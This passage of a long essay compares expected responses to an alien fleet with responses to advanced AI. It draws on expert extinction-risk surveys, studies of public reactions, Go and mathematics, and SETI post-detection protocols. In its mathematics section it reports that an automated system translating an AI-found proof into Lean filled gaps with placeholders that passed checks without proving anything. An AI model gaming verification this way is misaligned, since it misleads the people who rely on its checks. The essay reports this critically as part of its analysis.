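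The two sides studied different companies. METR studied Anthropic and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, a kind of evidence Naam distrusts. Naam relied on OpenAI and Google, and says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released enough detail. AI progress could be speeding up at Anthropic while real work at OpenAI remains difficult. Until the companies publish comparable figures, forecasts of 2027 and the 2040s are both defensible, though they call for very different preparations.

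### How likely is a disaster?

Estimates of the danger vary at least as much. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

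The median of these answers belongs in the last column of the worked example, not the "if it arrives" column. The researchers were estimating the overall danger, so they had already allowed for the possibility that powerful AI never comes, and multiplying by a chance of arrival would allow for that possibility twice. The median happens to equal the 10 per cent of the higher estimate, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the general question had no ten-year limit.

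Researchers who give personal estimates rarely attach the same conditions to them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from that autumn:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent, without a date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

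Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). That is about the same rate as the 20 per cent over twenty years he suggested in 2025.

A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of such a catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, according to the news service Omni's article *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

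The word "catastrophe" can also make experts look more worried about extinction than they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so it would be wrong to use the experts' estimates for the alien fleet's 20 per cent.

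Asking language models doesn't help either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect training data that includes the published expert polls.

### Benefits and the missing date

Many people expect AI to do more good than harm, which is a plausible reason for treating it differently from an invasion fleet. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, 57.5 per cent of experts, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. But people who are optimistic about AI can also fear it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level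 machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

The original aliens might have brought benefits too, but preparing for them would not have delayed their arrival, whereas slowing AI down could delay a medicine that it would have helped to discover. Expected benefits are therefore a serious objection to a ban or a long pause, but a much weaker one to safety research, testing and emergency planning, most of which would delay AI very little.

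The lack of a fixed date also makes it harder to plan. Governments could work backwards from the fleet's arrival, deciding what had to be ready in year three and what could wait until year eight. With AI, they could spend heavily on preparation and then find that nothing happens for decades. Hinton himself predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and later admitted to being out by about a factor of three, Digital Watch reports. A few such false alarms might make voters less willing to pay for the next round of preparation.

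But if the date is uncertain, advanced AI could arrive early as well as late. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later one. This favours measures that are useful on either timetable, such as better testing, over plans that depend on a single year.

People may not agree on when advanced AI has arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, using a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-trained person. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, but 52.4 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but it is hard to imagine researchers being this divided over whether an alien fleet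 had landed. A gradual arrival lets people learn from weaker systems before stronger ones appear, which is a good reason to hold some money back, but it also means there is never an obvious day to start responding.

### We could stop building it

The forecasts also differ from an alien timetable because people can change the outcome. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, and that they were not predicting whether governments would intervene. The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

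Some people will find our control over AI reassuring. They can argue that we could stop building it if it started to look too dangerous, so there is less need to mobilise in advance. Others can reply that this control makes inaction harder to excuse, because we would be responsible for creating AI but not for the arrival of an alien fleet. According to International Business Times, Hinton said at a conference in Geneva that we don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI, "but we are constructing it".

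The worked example shows why control matters even if we leave blame aside. Suppose the best preparations for the fleet would prevent only one disaster in ten, because the aliens' behaviour is mostly beyond our influence. That would lower the danger by two percentage points, from 20 to 18 per cent. If good preparation could prevent half of all AI disasters, because people design the systems and decide when to release them, it would lower the higher estimate by five points, from 10 to 5 per cent. The money would then be better spent on AI, even though AI is the smaller danger. On the sceptic's numbers, halving the danger from AI would gain only a tenth of a percentage point, so the sceptic would still put the aliens first.

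The word "we" is a weakness in the reply, because a company can stop its own work but not its rivals' work, and most people have no direct say in the matter. It is therefore unfair to blame humanity as a whole for failing to stop, but that doesn't make waiting any safer. Stopping later would require rivals to agree on what counts as too dangerous and to have some way to check that everyone had stopped. Those arrangements would take time to negotiate, so anyone relying on a late stop has a reason to start preparing for it now.

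### A test of consistency

Despite these differences, the comparison can still expose an inconsistency in what a person believes. Imagine an official who wants an enormous effort against an alien fleet with a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster, but wants almost nothing done about AI, which he or she gives a 10 per cent chance of causing one. The official could reply that preparation for AI wouldn't work, or would mean giving up too many benefits. The official might also decide that one of the probabilities was wrong, or that the effort against the fleet was excessive. If none of that seems right, the official should want more done about AI.

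About half of the AI Impacts respondents put the danger at 10 per cent or more, so many people in the field could find the test hard to pass, although some of them may already want a large response. The sceptic who puts the danger at 0.2 per cent passes easily.

Inconsistency is harder to show in a whole society than in one person. If half of a parliament believes the higher estimate and half believes the sceptic, the parliament may do very little even though each member is consistent. The 2014 article and Russell's out-of-office reply both describe humanity as if it were a single person who had failed to decide what to do. Much of what looks like neglect could be disagreement about the probabilities, which a better story about aliens won't resolve.

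The result of the test also doesn't determine how much to spend, or on what. No government has an agreed budget for an alien arrival that we could copy, and people who take hostile aliens seriously can reach the opposite conclusion about AI. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) argues that any advanced alien civilisation we meet will probably be an AGI, and a dangerous one. He draws partly on the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a Cixin Liu novel. According to this hypothesis, civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions, and a weaker one might suddenly overtake a stronger one, so the safest policy is to hide and to strike first at anyone they find.

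Naudé concludes that humanity should speed up AI development as a precaution against aliens. His aliens are at least as speculative as Russell's, and building a dangerous machine quickly seems an odd way to guard against a threat that may never come. But he too starts from the belief that we should prepare for superior aliens, so people who share that belief still have to decide whether AI is a threat or a defence.

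## Would people panic, rejoice or carry on as before?

Russell predicted pandemonium if aliens announced their arrival, while Van Belle expected people to act together. Nobody has received such an announcement, so nobody can test either guess directly. But psychologists have asked thousands of people how they would react to news of alien life, and other researchers have studied what listeners did when they mistook a radio play for news of a disaster. Go players and mathematicians have also faced machines that beat them at their own work, which may be the closest anyone has come to meeting a more intelligent entity.

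People in these cases reacted with wonder, fear, indifference, a sense of lost status or practical adaptation, often several at once. There is more evidence for wonder than for the others, but most of it is about reactions to microbes.

### Wonder at microbes

In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018) used a computer program to measure people's reactions from their word choice. The program calculates the percentage of words in a text that belong to lists such as positive emotion, negative emotion, reward and risk.

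The team, psychologists at Arizona State University, began with 15 news articles and official announcements. Seven were about the 1996 claim that a Martian meteorite contained fossil microbes, and six were about the 2017 discovery of Earth-like planets around another star. Only two were about possible alien technology. They covered speculation in 2015 that an enormous artificial structure was causing the odd dimming of Tabby's Star.

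The researchers then paid about 500 Americans a dollar each to imagine that scientists had just announced discovering microbes beyond Earth, and to describe how they and humanity would each react. In the last study, 256 other Americans read a New York Times report on the Martian meteorite and wrote down their response. Another 249 read a 2010 report about scientists creating a synthetic cell, which let the researchers check whether people are cheerful about new forms of life in general.

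| Text | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles and announcements | 1.33% | 0.50% |
| Own imagined reaction to alien microbes | 5.14% | 1.32% |
| Humanity's imagined reaction to alien microbes | 3.81% | 2.97% |
| Reaction to the report on the Martian meteorite | 4.69% | 0.52% |
| Reaction to the report on the synthetic cell | 5.10% | 2.01% |

In a 100-word answer about their own reaction, people used about five positive words and one negative word. They wrote more about rewards than about risks. The gap between positive and negative words was wider for the Martian fossils than for the synthetic cell, though the statistical evidence for that difference was borderline.

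Kwon and colleagues also asked people to rate two statements, one about being concerned about risks and the other about being excited about rewards. The average rating was 4.00 for risks and 2.52 for rewards, and they concluded that people saw more risk than reward, which conflicts with all the other results. But their paper gives the scale as 1 for "strongly agree" and 7 for "strongly disagree". If that is correct, the ratings should mean that people agreed more with the statement about rewards, which fits the other results. There is a small clue that the paper describes the scale wrongly. People who were keener to avoid disease scored higher on the risk statement, which makes little sense if a high score means being unconcerned. If so, people were cheerful when they wrote in their own words and worried more when someone asked them about risk.

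People also expected humanity to take the news worse than they would themselves. Positive words outnumbered negative ones by nearly four percentage points when people wrote about their own reaction, but by less than one point when they wrote about humanity's. Russell and his successors usually ask how humanity would react in their thought experiment, so readers who predict panic may be calm about aliens themselves but have a low opinion of other people.

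*How Would We React to Finding Aliens?* (Drake, 2018), published by National Geographic, reported that several researchers doubted the results were much of a guide to how people would react to intelligent aliens. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, was not surprised that people were relaxed about microbes. He pointed out that nobody rioted in 1996, probably because most people regard microscopic aliens as neither threatening nor enlightening. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning objected to generalising from a sample of mostly white Americans to all humans, and to sorting words into "positive" and "negative" when the interesting reactions are more complicated. A person reading one article alone also misses the arguments with friends, social media posts and contradictory reports that would follow a real discovery.

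The researchers acknowledged that people might react very differently to intelligent life. Michael Varnum, one of the four, told reporters that people wouldn't be happy if a hostile armada turned up near Jupiter. That scenario is close to Hinton's invasion fleet, and the 2018 study provides no evidence about how people would react to it.

### When the aliens come closer

Varnum later analysed press coverage of the idea that 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system, might be a spaceship, which is slightly closer to an announced arrival. Positive words again outnumbered negative ones, according to unpublished results described in Arizona State University's *The future of humans' relationship with space and alien life* (2018). This is weak evidence of how people would react to a confirmed spaceship, because journalists covering an entertaining but unlikely idea have little reason to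 sound frightened.

Varnum and Jung Yul Kwon then surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain, Australia, Canada, Mexico and Spain, asking about intelligent life as well as microbes, according to Arizona State University's *Earth to aliens* (2019). The preliminary responses were almost uniformly positive, except that British respondents thought contact with intelligent aliens somewhat risky.

The most useful survey for this purpose, *The global survey "Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence"* (Anton, Bohlander and Elliott, 2025), asked people what they would do as well as how they would feel. Its first results cover 6,515 people in 88 countries, who answered in the second half of 2024. Of these respondents, 70 per cent said they would be excited by a radio signal that nobody could decipher, and 32 per cent said they would be worried. An alien object of unknown purpose on the Moon would excite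 80 per cent and worry 23 per cent.

The researchers then described an alien spacecraft that enters Earth's orbit and makes no contact. Respondents could agree with as many of these reactions as they liked:

- 63.6 per cent would follow the news but otherwise carry on as usual
- 45.9 per cent would stockpile food
- 21.9 per cent would go somewhere they could be safe
- 20.9 per cent would withdraw as much cash as possible
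- 12.4 per cent would stop going to work and stay at home

The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least about one person in ten agreed that they would both carry on as usual and stockpile food. Perhaps they don't consider stockpiling a change in behaviour. But if nearly half of all households bought extra food in the same week, shop shelves would soon be empty, and television pictures of them would look like panic even if every shopper had been calm.

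Anton and colleagues also asked how severe the effects on human society would be. About a third of respondents expected severe or existential effects from microbes in our solar system, 58 per cent from a radio signal, and 75 per cent from an alien craft arriving in orbit. So most respondents expected a spacecraft in orbit to change the world profoundly, yet most would also carry on as usual. Russell thought it absurd that people respond to AI with much the same combination of beliefs and behaviour.

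We can't use the survey to estimate how common these attitudes are in the general population, because three-quarters of respondents were men, more than half came from Germany, and 60 per cent believed that aliens had already visited Earth. People who believe that may be unusually relaxed about another visit. People are also often poor at predicting their own feelings, let alone their actions.

### Fear, and the fear of other people's fear

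The standard evidence for panic is Orson Welles's radio adaptation of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on the American network CBS on 30 October 1938. Welles presented much of the play as live news of Martians landing in New Jersey and advancing on Manhattan, and newspapers reported widespread panic. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, estimated in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) that about six million people heard the play and that it frightened or disturbed at least a million of them.

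Cantril's book, which established the broadcast as a classic case of mass panic, drew its detailed evidence from interviews with 135 people. He had chosen more than 100 of them because the play had upset them. The interviews can help explain why some listeners believed the play was real, for example because they tuned in late, but they can't show how many did.

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013) that the panic was tiny. They cited a ratings company that telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2 per cent listening to Welles's programme. None of those households said they were listening to a news broadcast. In their view, newspapers exaggerated the panic to make radio look irresponsible, because radio had been taking their advertising.

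Harrison (2015), in *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, also concluded that the press had overstated the panic, although he accepted that people were frightened. Most listeners didn't take the play at face value. Some who were alarmed tried other stations, found the normal programmes and calmed down. Several supposed examples of panic, such as sealing the doors and windows, fetching a fiancée from the danger zone or reporting to an armoury for duty, would have been sensible if Martians really were attacking with poison gas.

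There are better numbers for a Swedish radio programme from the 1970s that described a fictional accident at the Barsebäck nuclear power station as if it had happened. Harrison reports that it frightened about 8 per cent of the audience and that about 1 per cent did anything in response. Nobody panicked, but the media again claimed that many people had.

Both broadcasts only partly show how people would react to a real alien announcement. Listeners who checked the facts in 1938 felt better, but astronomers would confirm a genuine message to anyone who checked. The fictional Martians also arrived within the hour, which left governments no time to explain anything. If a frightening announcement came thirty years before the aliens arrived, people would probably feel less immediate terror but worry for far longer.

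The belief that other people will panic itself affects how people respond. In 1953 the Robertson Panel, a group of scientists the CIA convened to study flying saucers, warned of mass hysteria. After pulsars were discovered in 1967, astronomers seriously considered for a while that the regular radio pulses might be artificial, and labelled the sources LGM-1 to LGM-4, for "little green men". One researcher thought of burning the results so that someone could rediscover the signals when the public was better prepared. Pulsars turned out to be natural, but if they had been alien beacons, a scientist's fear of public panic might have delayed any preparation.

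Kluger (2015), in *Hoping to Meet E.T.?*, accepted that people had celebrated the supposed Martian fossil, but expected them to react badly to a landing because it would bring out our habit of dividing into hostile groups. He pointed to the American reaction to Ebola, when people called for grounding all flights and quarantining all travellers. This is a better argument that people would respond with fear than the 1938 broadcast, because it doesn't depend on stampedes or empty streets. Frightened voters would only have to demand drastic measures, which politicians might then adopt.

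### Staying at home

Disaster researchers use "panic" more narrowly than most people do, generally to mean flight or other frantic behaviour in which people stop thinking about the consequences or about anyone else. Running from a flood is not panic in this sense. The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, argued for decades that panic was rare and that people caught in disasters mostly tried to help one another.

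Andreas Schwarz applies similar findings to aliens. He heads a research group on risk, crisis and science communication at the Technical University of Ilmenau in Germany, which lists him as a member of the SETI Post-Detection Hub, a group that studies what should happen after a discovery. In a 2026 interview for BBC Science Focus' *'We're not prepared!'*, he said people may overestimate how quickly others would panic, even if an alien mothership broke through the clouds. Most crises and disasters don't cause panic. Sometimes people care too little, and many who receive a hurricane or tsunami warning stay at home.

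Some people stay at home during a hurricane because they have no car or nowhere to go, and others because they remember earlier false alarms. But hurricane warnings are among the clearest that governments issue. If many people ignore a warning about a storm that is only days away, a message that aliens will arrive in thirty to fifty years may not disturb them much.

The comet 3I/ATLAS gave researchers a real rumour about aliens to study. It was the third known object from outside the solar system when astronomers spotted it in the summer of 2025. Avi Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard, suggested in a speculative paper that it might be technological and possibly hostile. Most astronomers correctly thought it was a comet.

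Schwarz studied the reactions on social media and found that a considerable number of people were concerned, according to BBC Science Focus, though the interview gives no figure. He warned that algorithms promote fearful posts and often amplify misinformation. This makes it hard to judge the public mood from what people see online.

Mert Bayar of the University of Washington counted roughly 700,000 posts about the comet on X between July and late November 2025, GeekWire reported. About 40 per cent mentioned aliens or alien technology. A post that mentions aliens may be a joke or a correction, and one enthusiast can write hundreds of them, so this figure is a poor measure of public alarm. Bayar concluded that the conversation had largely stayed among people who already followed UFO stories.

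The rumour did reach some people outside that group. *How did interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS capture our imagination in 2025?* describes coverage on cable news, a viral request for information from Kim Kardashian, and letters from members of Congress asking NASA to release its data. The International Astronomical Union, the professional body for astronomers, countered the rumours with a page of checked facts, videos and answers to common questions (*Comet 3IAtlas*). A few people worried and some enjoyed themselves, but almost everybody else carried on as before.

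Carrying on was the right response, because the experts were right about the comet. Indifference to a doubtful claim is therefore poor evidence of how people would respond to a confirmed one. The comet case is still closer to the situation with AI than the original thought experiment is, since in both the public hears a few credentialed people warn of something enormous while other experts say there is little to worry about.

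### Lee Sedol and the players who came after him

People who meet a more capable mind may also lose their sense of being good at something. This happened to Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. He had expected to beat AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, by a wide margin, but he lost four games to one. After the third loss, which decided the match, he said the defeat was his own and not humankind's.

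Lee continued to play professionally for more than three years. When he retired in November 2019, at 36, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so the machine may not have been the only reason. But he was clearly describing a loss of status. AlphaGo had made being the best human seem less worth the effort, even though it hadn't threatened his life or his income.

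*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, measures how other Go professionals adapted. It uses more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a Go program stronger than any human estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the player's decision.

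By this measure, professionals began to play significantly better once superhuman programs had appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these moves were more likely to be good. So the players did more than memorise the programs' openings, although they surely did some of that. People had studied Go for thousands of years and still had plenty to learn from programs that played differently.

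Shin and colleagues measured players' moves, not their morale, and a player who gave up in despair would drop out of the data. Go players also encountered a superior intelligence under unusually comfortable conditions. The rules stayed the same, and professionals could still play one another for prizes in front of an audience. Within a few years they could run comparable programs on their own computers and use them to analyze any position. Superior aliens might not share their knowledge so freely, and a superintelligence could be better than people at everything, including whatever they took up after losing at Go.

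### The mathematicians' first-contact problem

Mathematicians have had less time to adjust. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and conjectured an upper limit, which specialists had believed ever since. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to find arrangements of points that exceed the limit.

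*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how mathematicians responded. On the same day, nine of them published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form other people could follow. One of the nine was Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. He wrote that if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, he would not have hesitated to recommend accepting it.

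The nine responded professionally and generously, judging the proof as they would have judged a colleague's and then improving it. But they were a few experts who chose to take part, and at least one had a reputation that AI could not threaten. A doctoral student hoping for a first job might have felt more like Lee Sedol.

Park worries less about mathematicians' feelings than about whether there will be enough mathematicians. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a reduction of 30 per cent. Park blames budget cuts, university restructuring and the belief that nobody needs to pay humans to do mathematics if machines can do it. Budget cuts and restructuring could explain all of these reductions, and Park cites no department that gave AI as its reason. The figures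 are therefore weak evidence that AI has already lowered the profession's status.

His essay also makes an unusual first-contact comparison, in which the "first-contact problem" is already under way without any dramatic encounter. Institutions are gradually getting used to acting on recommendations whose real reasoning the people in charge cannot follow. An AI system might advise on military supplies or financial risk and be right so often that nobody can do without it. It can explain itself in fluent English, but the explanation may not be valid. Park says nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive soon, late or never, and he doesn't expect people to meet it as equals if it comes.

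In this version, the danger comes from people adapting too well, which would attract less attention than panic. An official who accepts a good recommendation without understanding it is acting reasonably, since checking takes time and the system is usually right. But after enough of these decisions, an institution may have nobody left who could notice a bad recommendation.

Park proposes that AI systems should state the claims behind important decisions in a formal language that other software can check. The unit distance result shows how difficult this can be. One team used an automated system to try to translate the disproof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checks without proving anything. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. People with the right training could tell what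 had actually been proved, which is why Park wants to keep training them. He is arguing for more mathematics funding, which gives him a reason to stress the subject's usefulness, but the failed translation supports his argument.

### What if people would shrug at aliens too?

Russell's joke depends on a contrast between pandemonium over aliens and an out-of-office reply about AI. The surveys, the radio programmes and the disaster research all make the pandemonium doubtful. If people would treat the message from Sirius much as they treat a hurricane warning, with some excitement, some worry and some buying of extra supplies, then their muted response to AI is no longer odd, because they would be neglecting the aliens too.

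This weakens the charge that the public is inconsistent, but not the charge that it is neglecting AI. Someone who would ignore an approaching alien fleet and also ignores AI is consistent, but could be wrong in both cases. People may be slow to respond to AI because they are slow to respond to any distant danger, in which case their slowness needs no explanation specific to machines.

A government could mobilise while the public stayed calm, since a few thousand officials can make a start while everyone else goes to work as usual. None of these studies tested what officials would do. The 64 per cent in Anton and colleagues' study who would carry on as usual therefore don't refute Linney's picture of a Cabinet in permanent session, and the excited answers about microbes don't support it.

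The largest gap in the evidence is how reactions change over time. Participants in the 2018 study wrote for a few minutes, and the 1938 radio broadcast about a Martian invasion lasted an hour. If an arrival were announced decades ahead, people would have time to form political parties, follow false prophets or lose interest, and no survey can reproduce that. Kwon and colleagues asked whether first reactions to alien life would last, but didn't test it.

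The Go and mathematics cases cover longer periods and real encounters, and they give some grounds for optimism about how people cope with being outdone. But people adapted afterwards. Go professionals improved by studying programs that had already beaten them, and the defeats hurt little except their pride. A government that plans to adapt to superintelligence in the same way, after seeing what it can do, is assuming it will be able to learn from its first defeat.

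## What have institutions prepared for contact with aliens, and would it serve for AI?

Since 1989, astronomers have had post-detection protocols, which are voluntary rules for what scientists should do after finding evidence of intelligent aliens. They adopted a new version in June 2026. The rules work best for a faint, distant signal. No government appears to have a plan for the arrival of aliens, which is what Russell and Hinton ask people to imagine.

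### From Brookings to the first rules

In November 1960 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, delivered a report that NASA had commissioned on how space activities might affect human affairs. Congress published it the following year. Only a few pages dealt with alien life. Donald Michael, the social scientist who led the study, and his colleagues warned that societies sure of their place in the universe had sometimes disintegrated after meeting unfamiliar ones. They also speculated that scientists and engineers might take the discovery of superior creatures worst, because their professions depend so much on mastering nature.

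Michael's team recommended studying public attitudes and how people and their leaders had behaved during dramatic and unfamiliar events. They also asked how leaders might present the news to the public or withhold it, and for what purpose. The team was suggesting a subject for study and did not recommend secrecy, though believers in a UFO cover-up have often quoted the question.

Actual instructions came nearly thirty years later, in 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body of space experts, adopted its first declaration on the subject. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a voluntary framework for checking a discovery, sharing the information and consulting other countries. In 1995 the academy's SETI committee drafted a supplement on whether and how to answer a signal. The academy presented both documents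 to the United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in 2000, but the supplement remained a draft.

A shorter version, still mainly about radio signals, followed in 2010. *Signal in the Noise* (Boyle, 2024) quotes its rule that astronomers would not reply "without first seeking guidance and consent" from a body such as the United Nations. By 2022 the committee thought the text needed rewriting to account for social media and AI.

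The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. This overstates participation, because Garrett and colleagues invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft but received 30 responses to the main form. Over 70 per cent of those who rated the draft gave it at least 8 out of 10, but that is about twenty people, too few to show that the whole profession supports the rules.

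### What a discoverer should do

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) contains eight principles. They are easiest to follow through the example of an astronomer who has just picked up a strange, narrow-band radio signal.

The astronomer's first job is to check whether the signal is real. Ideally, more than one organisation should observe it, with different instruments and methods, because a fault in one telescope is unlikely to turn up in another. The astronomer has no duty to tell the public about the signal during these checks, but may need to say something to stop rumours. If the signal turns out to have a human source, such as a mobile phone mast, and the public has already heard about it, the astronomer should promptly announce what caused it.

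A detection may be impossible to keep secret anyway. Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee and led the rewriting, told Cooper (2026, *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*) that even small groups find it hard to keep such secrets. News of the first gravitational wave detection leaked before publication, as did news of BLC-1, a candidate alien signal that proved to be radio interference from Earth.

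Once the investigators agree that aliens produced the signal and the discoverers judge the evidence credible, the discoverers should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. The discoverers or their institution should have the chance to make the first announcement. They should also submit a full report for peer review, including the data, the analysis and any message they have found.

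The discoverers should then protect the data by keeping copies in at least two parts of the world, with tamper-proof records. They should publish their analysis code so that others can repeat the work. They should also seek an international agreement to keep human transmitters off the signal's frequency, since a few broadcasts could drown it out.

Protecting the discoverers gets much more attention than before. Researchers may refuse to speak to journalists or appear on social media, and their institutions should protect their safety and careers. The academy's announcement mentions harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details online). A standing sub-committee with members from astronomy, law, ethics and the social sciences is to advise on everything that follows a discovery.

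Finally, nobody should reply before the outcome of consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, in which SETI researchers are to take part. Committee members argued over this rule for longer than most others. Garrett and colleagues report that the draft of October 2024 was stricter than the 2010 version, and that the draft of August 2025 offered a milder version for discussion. The final text doesn't repeat the 2010 requirement of consent. It also leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement that nobody has yet concluded, so it isn't clear what an astronomer should do if the talks never end.

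### Who has to obey?

Nobody has to follow the principles. They are mostly things that people "should" do, and Cooper notes that they have no legal standing. Garrett's group considered asking organisations to sign the declaration, but decided to treat it as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field. This avoids the awkwardness of some observatories signing and others refusing, but it also means that no institution has formally promised to follow it.

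Garrett expects the discovery to come from an astronomer who is looking for something else and notices an anomaly in the data. That astronomer may never have heard of the declaration and may post the finding online the same evening. If a government decided to take over, the academy could only object. Jason Wright, who directs a centre for SETI research at Penn State, told Boyle that there is "no chain of command", no hierarchy and no authority.

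A voluntary rule can still work if people have their own reasons to follow it. Wright gave the example of Chinese astronomers who picked up a candidate signal with the FAST telescope in 2022 and immediately shared it with colleagues abroad, though no treaty required them to. They presumably wanted to know whether the signal was real, and other astronomers could help them find out.

### When the aliens come here

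The declaration excludes unexplained objects in the Earth's atmosphere. According to Cooper, some members of the committee, including Avi Loeb, wanted to cover UFOs, but most thought the claims about them weren't scientifically rigorous. Garrett set the boundary at 100 kilometres above the ground. The rules would therefore apply to an alien probe passing through the solar system, and its discoverer could follow them to verify and announce it, but they don't cover government decisions such as whether to evacuate a city.

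That would be a job for states, and they have shown little interest. A source at the UN's space office told Boyle that it had no mandate to work on extraterrestrials and that no member state was discussing them there. According to a 2007 briefing for Britain's defence secretary, quoted by Clarke, the ministry had no interest in alien visitors, only in the security of British airspace. That policy is reasonable if no visitors are expected, but it might cover only the start of a real visit.

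British officials later began to think about how to handle a discovery of alien life. In December 2023 the Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe asked the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, at a House of Commons committee whether such a discovery was on the government's risk register, and he could hear people sniggering as he asked. Donelan said that, to the best of her knowledge, it was not. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, said the department had "a small effort within our space team" on how to handle such an announcement. She thought the most likely discovery was simple microbial life fairly close to Earth, which could be good for British science.

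The department also began a written study, *UK readiness for black swan scientific events* (rare, high-impact events that people fail to foresee), using the discovery of life beyond Earth as its example. The blogger konstantins, in *Exopolitics*, posted an account of the study by a former official who handled UFO reports at the defence ministry in the 1990s. The text appears to come from BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *If we made contact with aliens, what would happen?*. According to the account, the department's Ideas Lab produced an outline in 2023 and later an eight-page draft, but the study was paused indefinitely in 2024. Munby's evidence that the same department did some work of this kind in the same year supports the general picture, but the title, length and pause rest on the former official's word alone.

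NASA seems to have got no further. In June 2025 its staff discussed how to announce any discovery of alien life, according to internal records obtained by The Black Vault, a website that publishes government files (*NASA Documents Show Renewed Internal Planning on How to Announce Discovery*). The released pages, many of them partly blacked out, contain no approved plan.

These preparations mostly concern what to tell the public. Helen McCaw, who worked at the Bank of England for ten years until 2012, worried about what people would then do with their money. The Independent's *Bank of England must plan for a financial crisis triggered by aliens* reported in January 2026 that she had written to the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, asking for a contingency plan. She believed the American government was partway through revealing that a non-human intelligence exists. She expected prices to swing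 violently because traders would have no familiar way to value anything. They might rush into gold, or sell it if they thought alien technology would soon make precious metals plentiful. IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Involving Advanced AI Could Trigger A Global Financial Collapse* also quoted her warning that bank failures could bring down the payment system and lead to rioting.

McCaw's belief about the American government is poorly supported, but her plan doesn't depend on it. A bank run can start whenever enough people believe that something has changed, or that others will believe it. Central banks already have ways to lend to a bank in trouble, whatever frightened its customers, so much of the plan she wants may already exist under another name.

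In July 2026, Bailey answered questions from Parliament about advanced AI and cybersecurity in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*. The next month, Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy* reported a letter to the G20 group of large economies in which he called the effect of AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. At least one important official has therefore publicly given AI the attention that Russell thought people would save for aliens, which is sensible because we have had no warning that aliens are coming.

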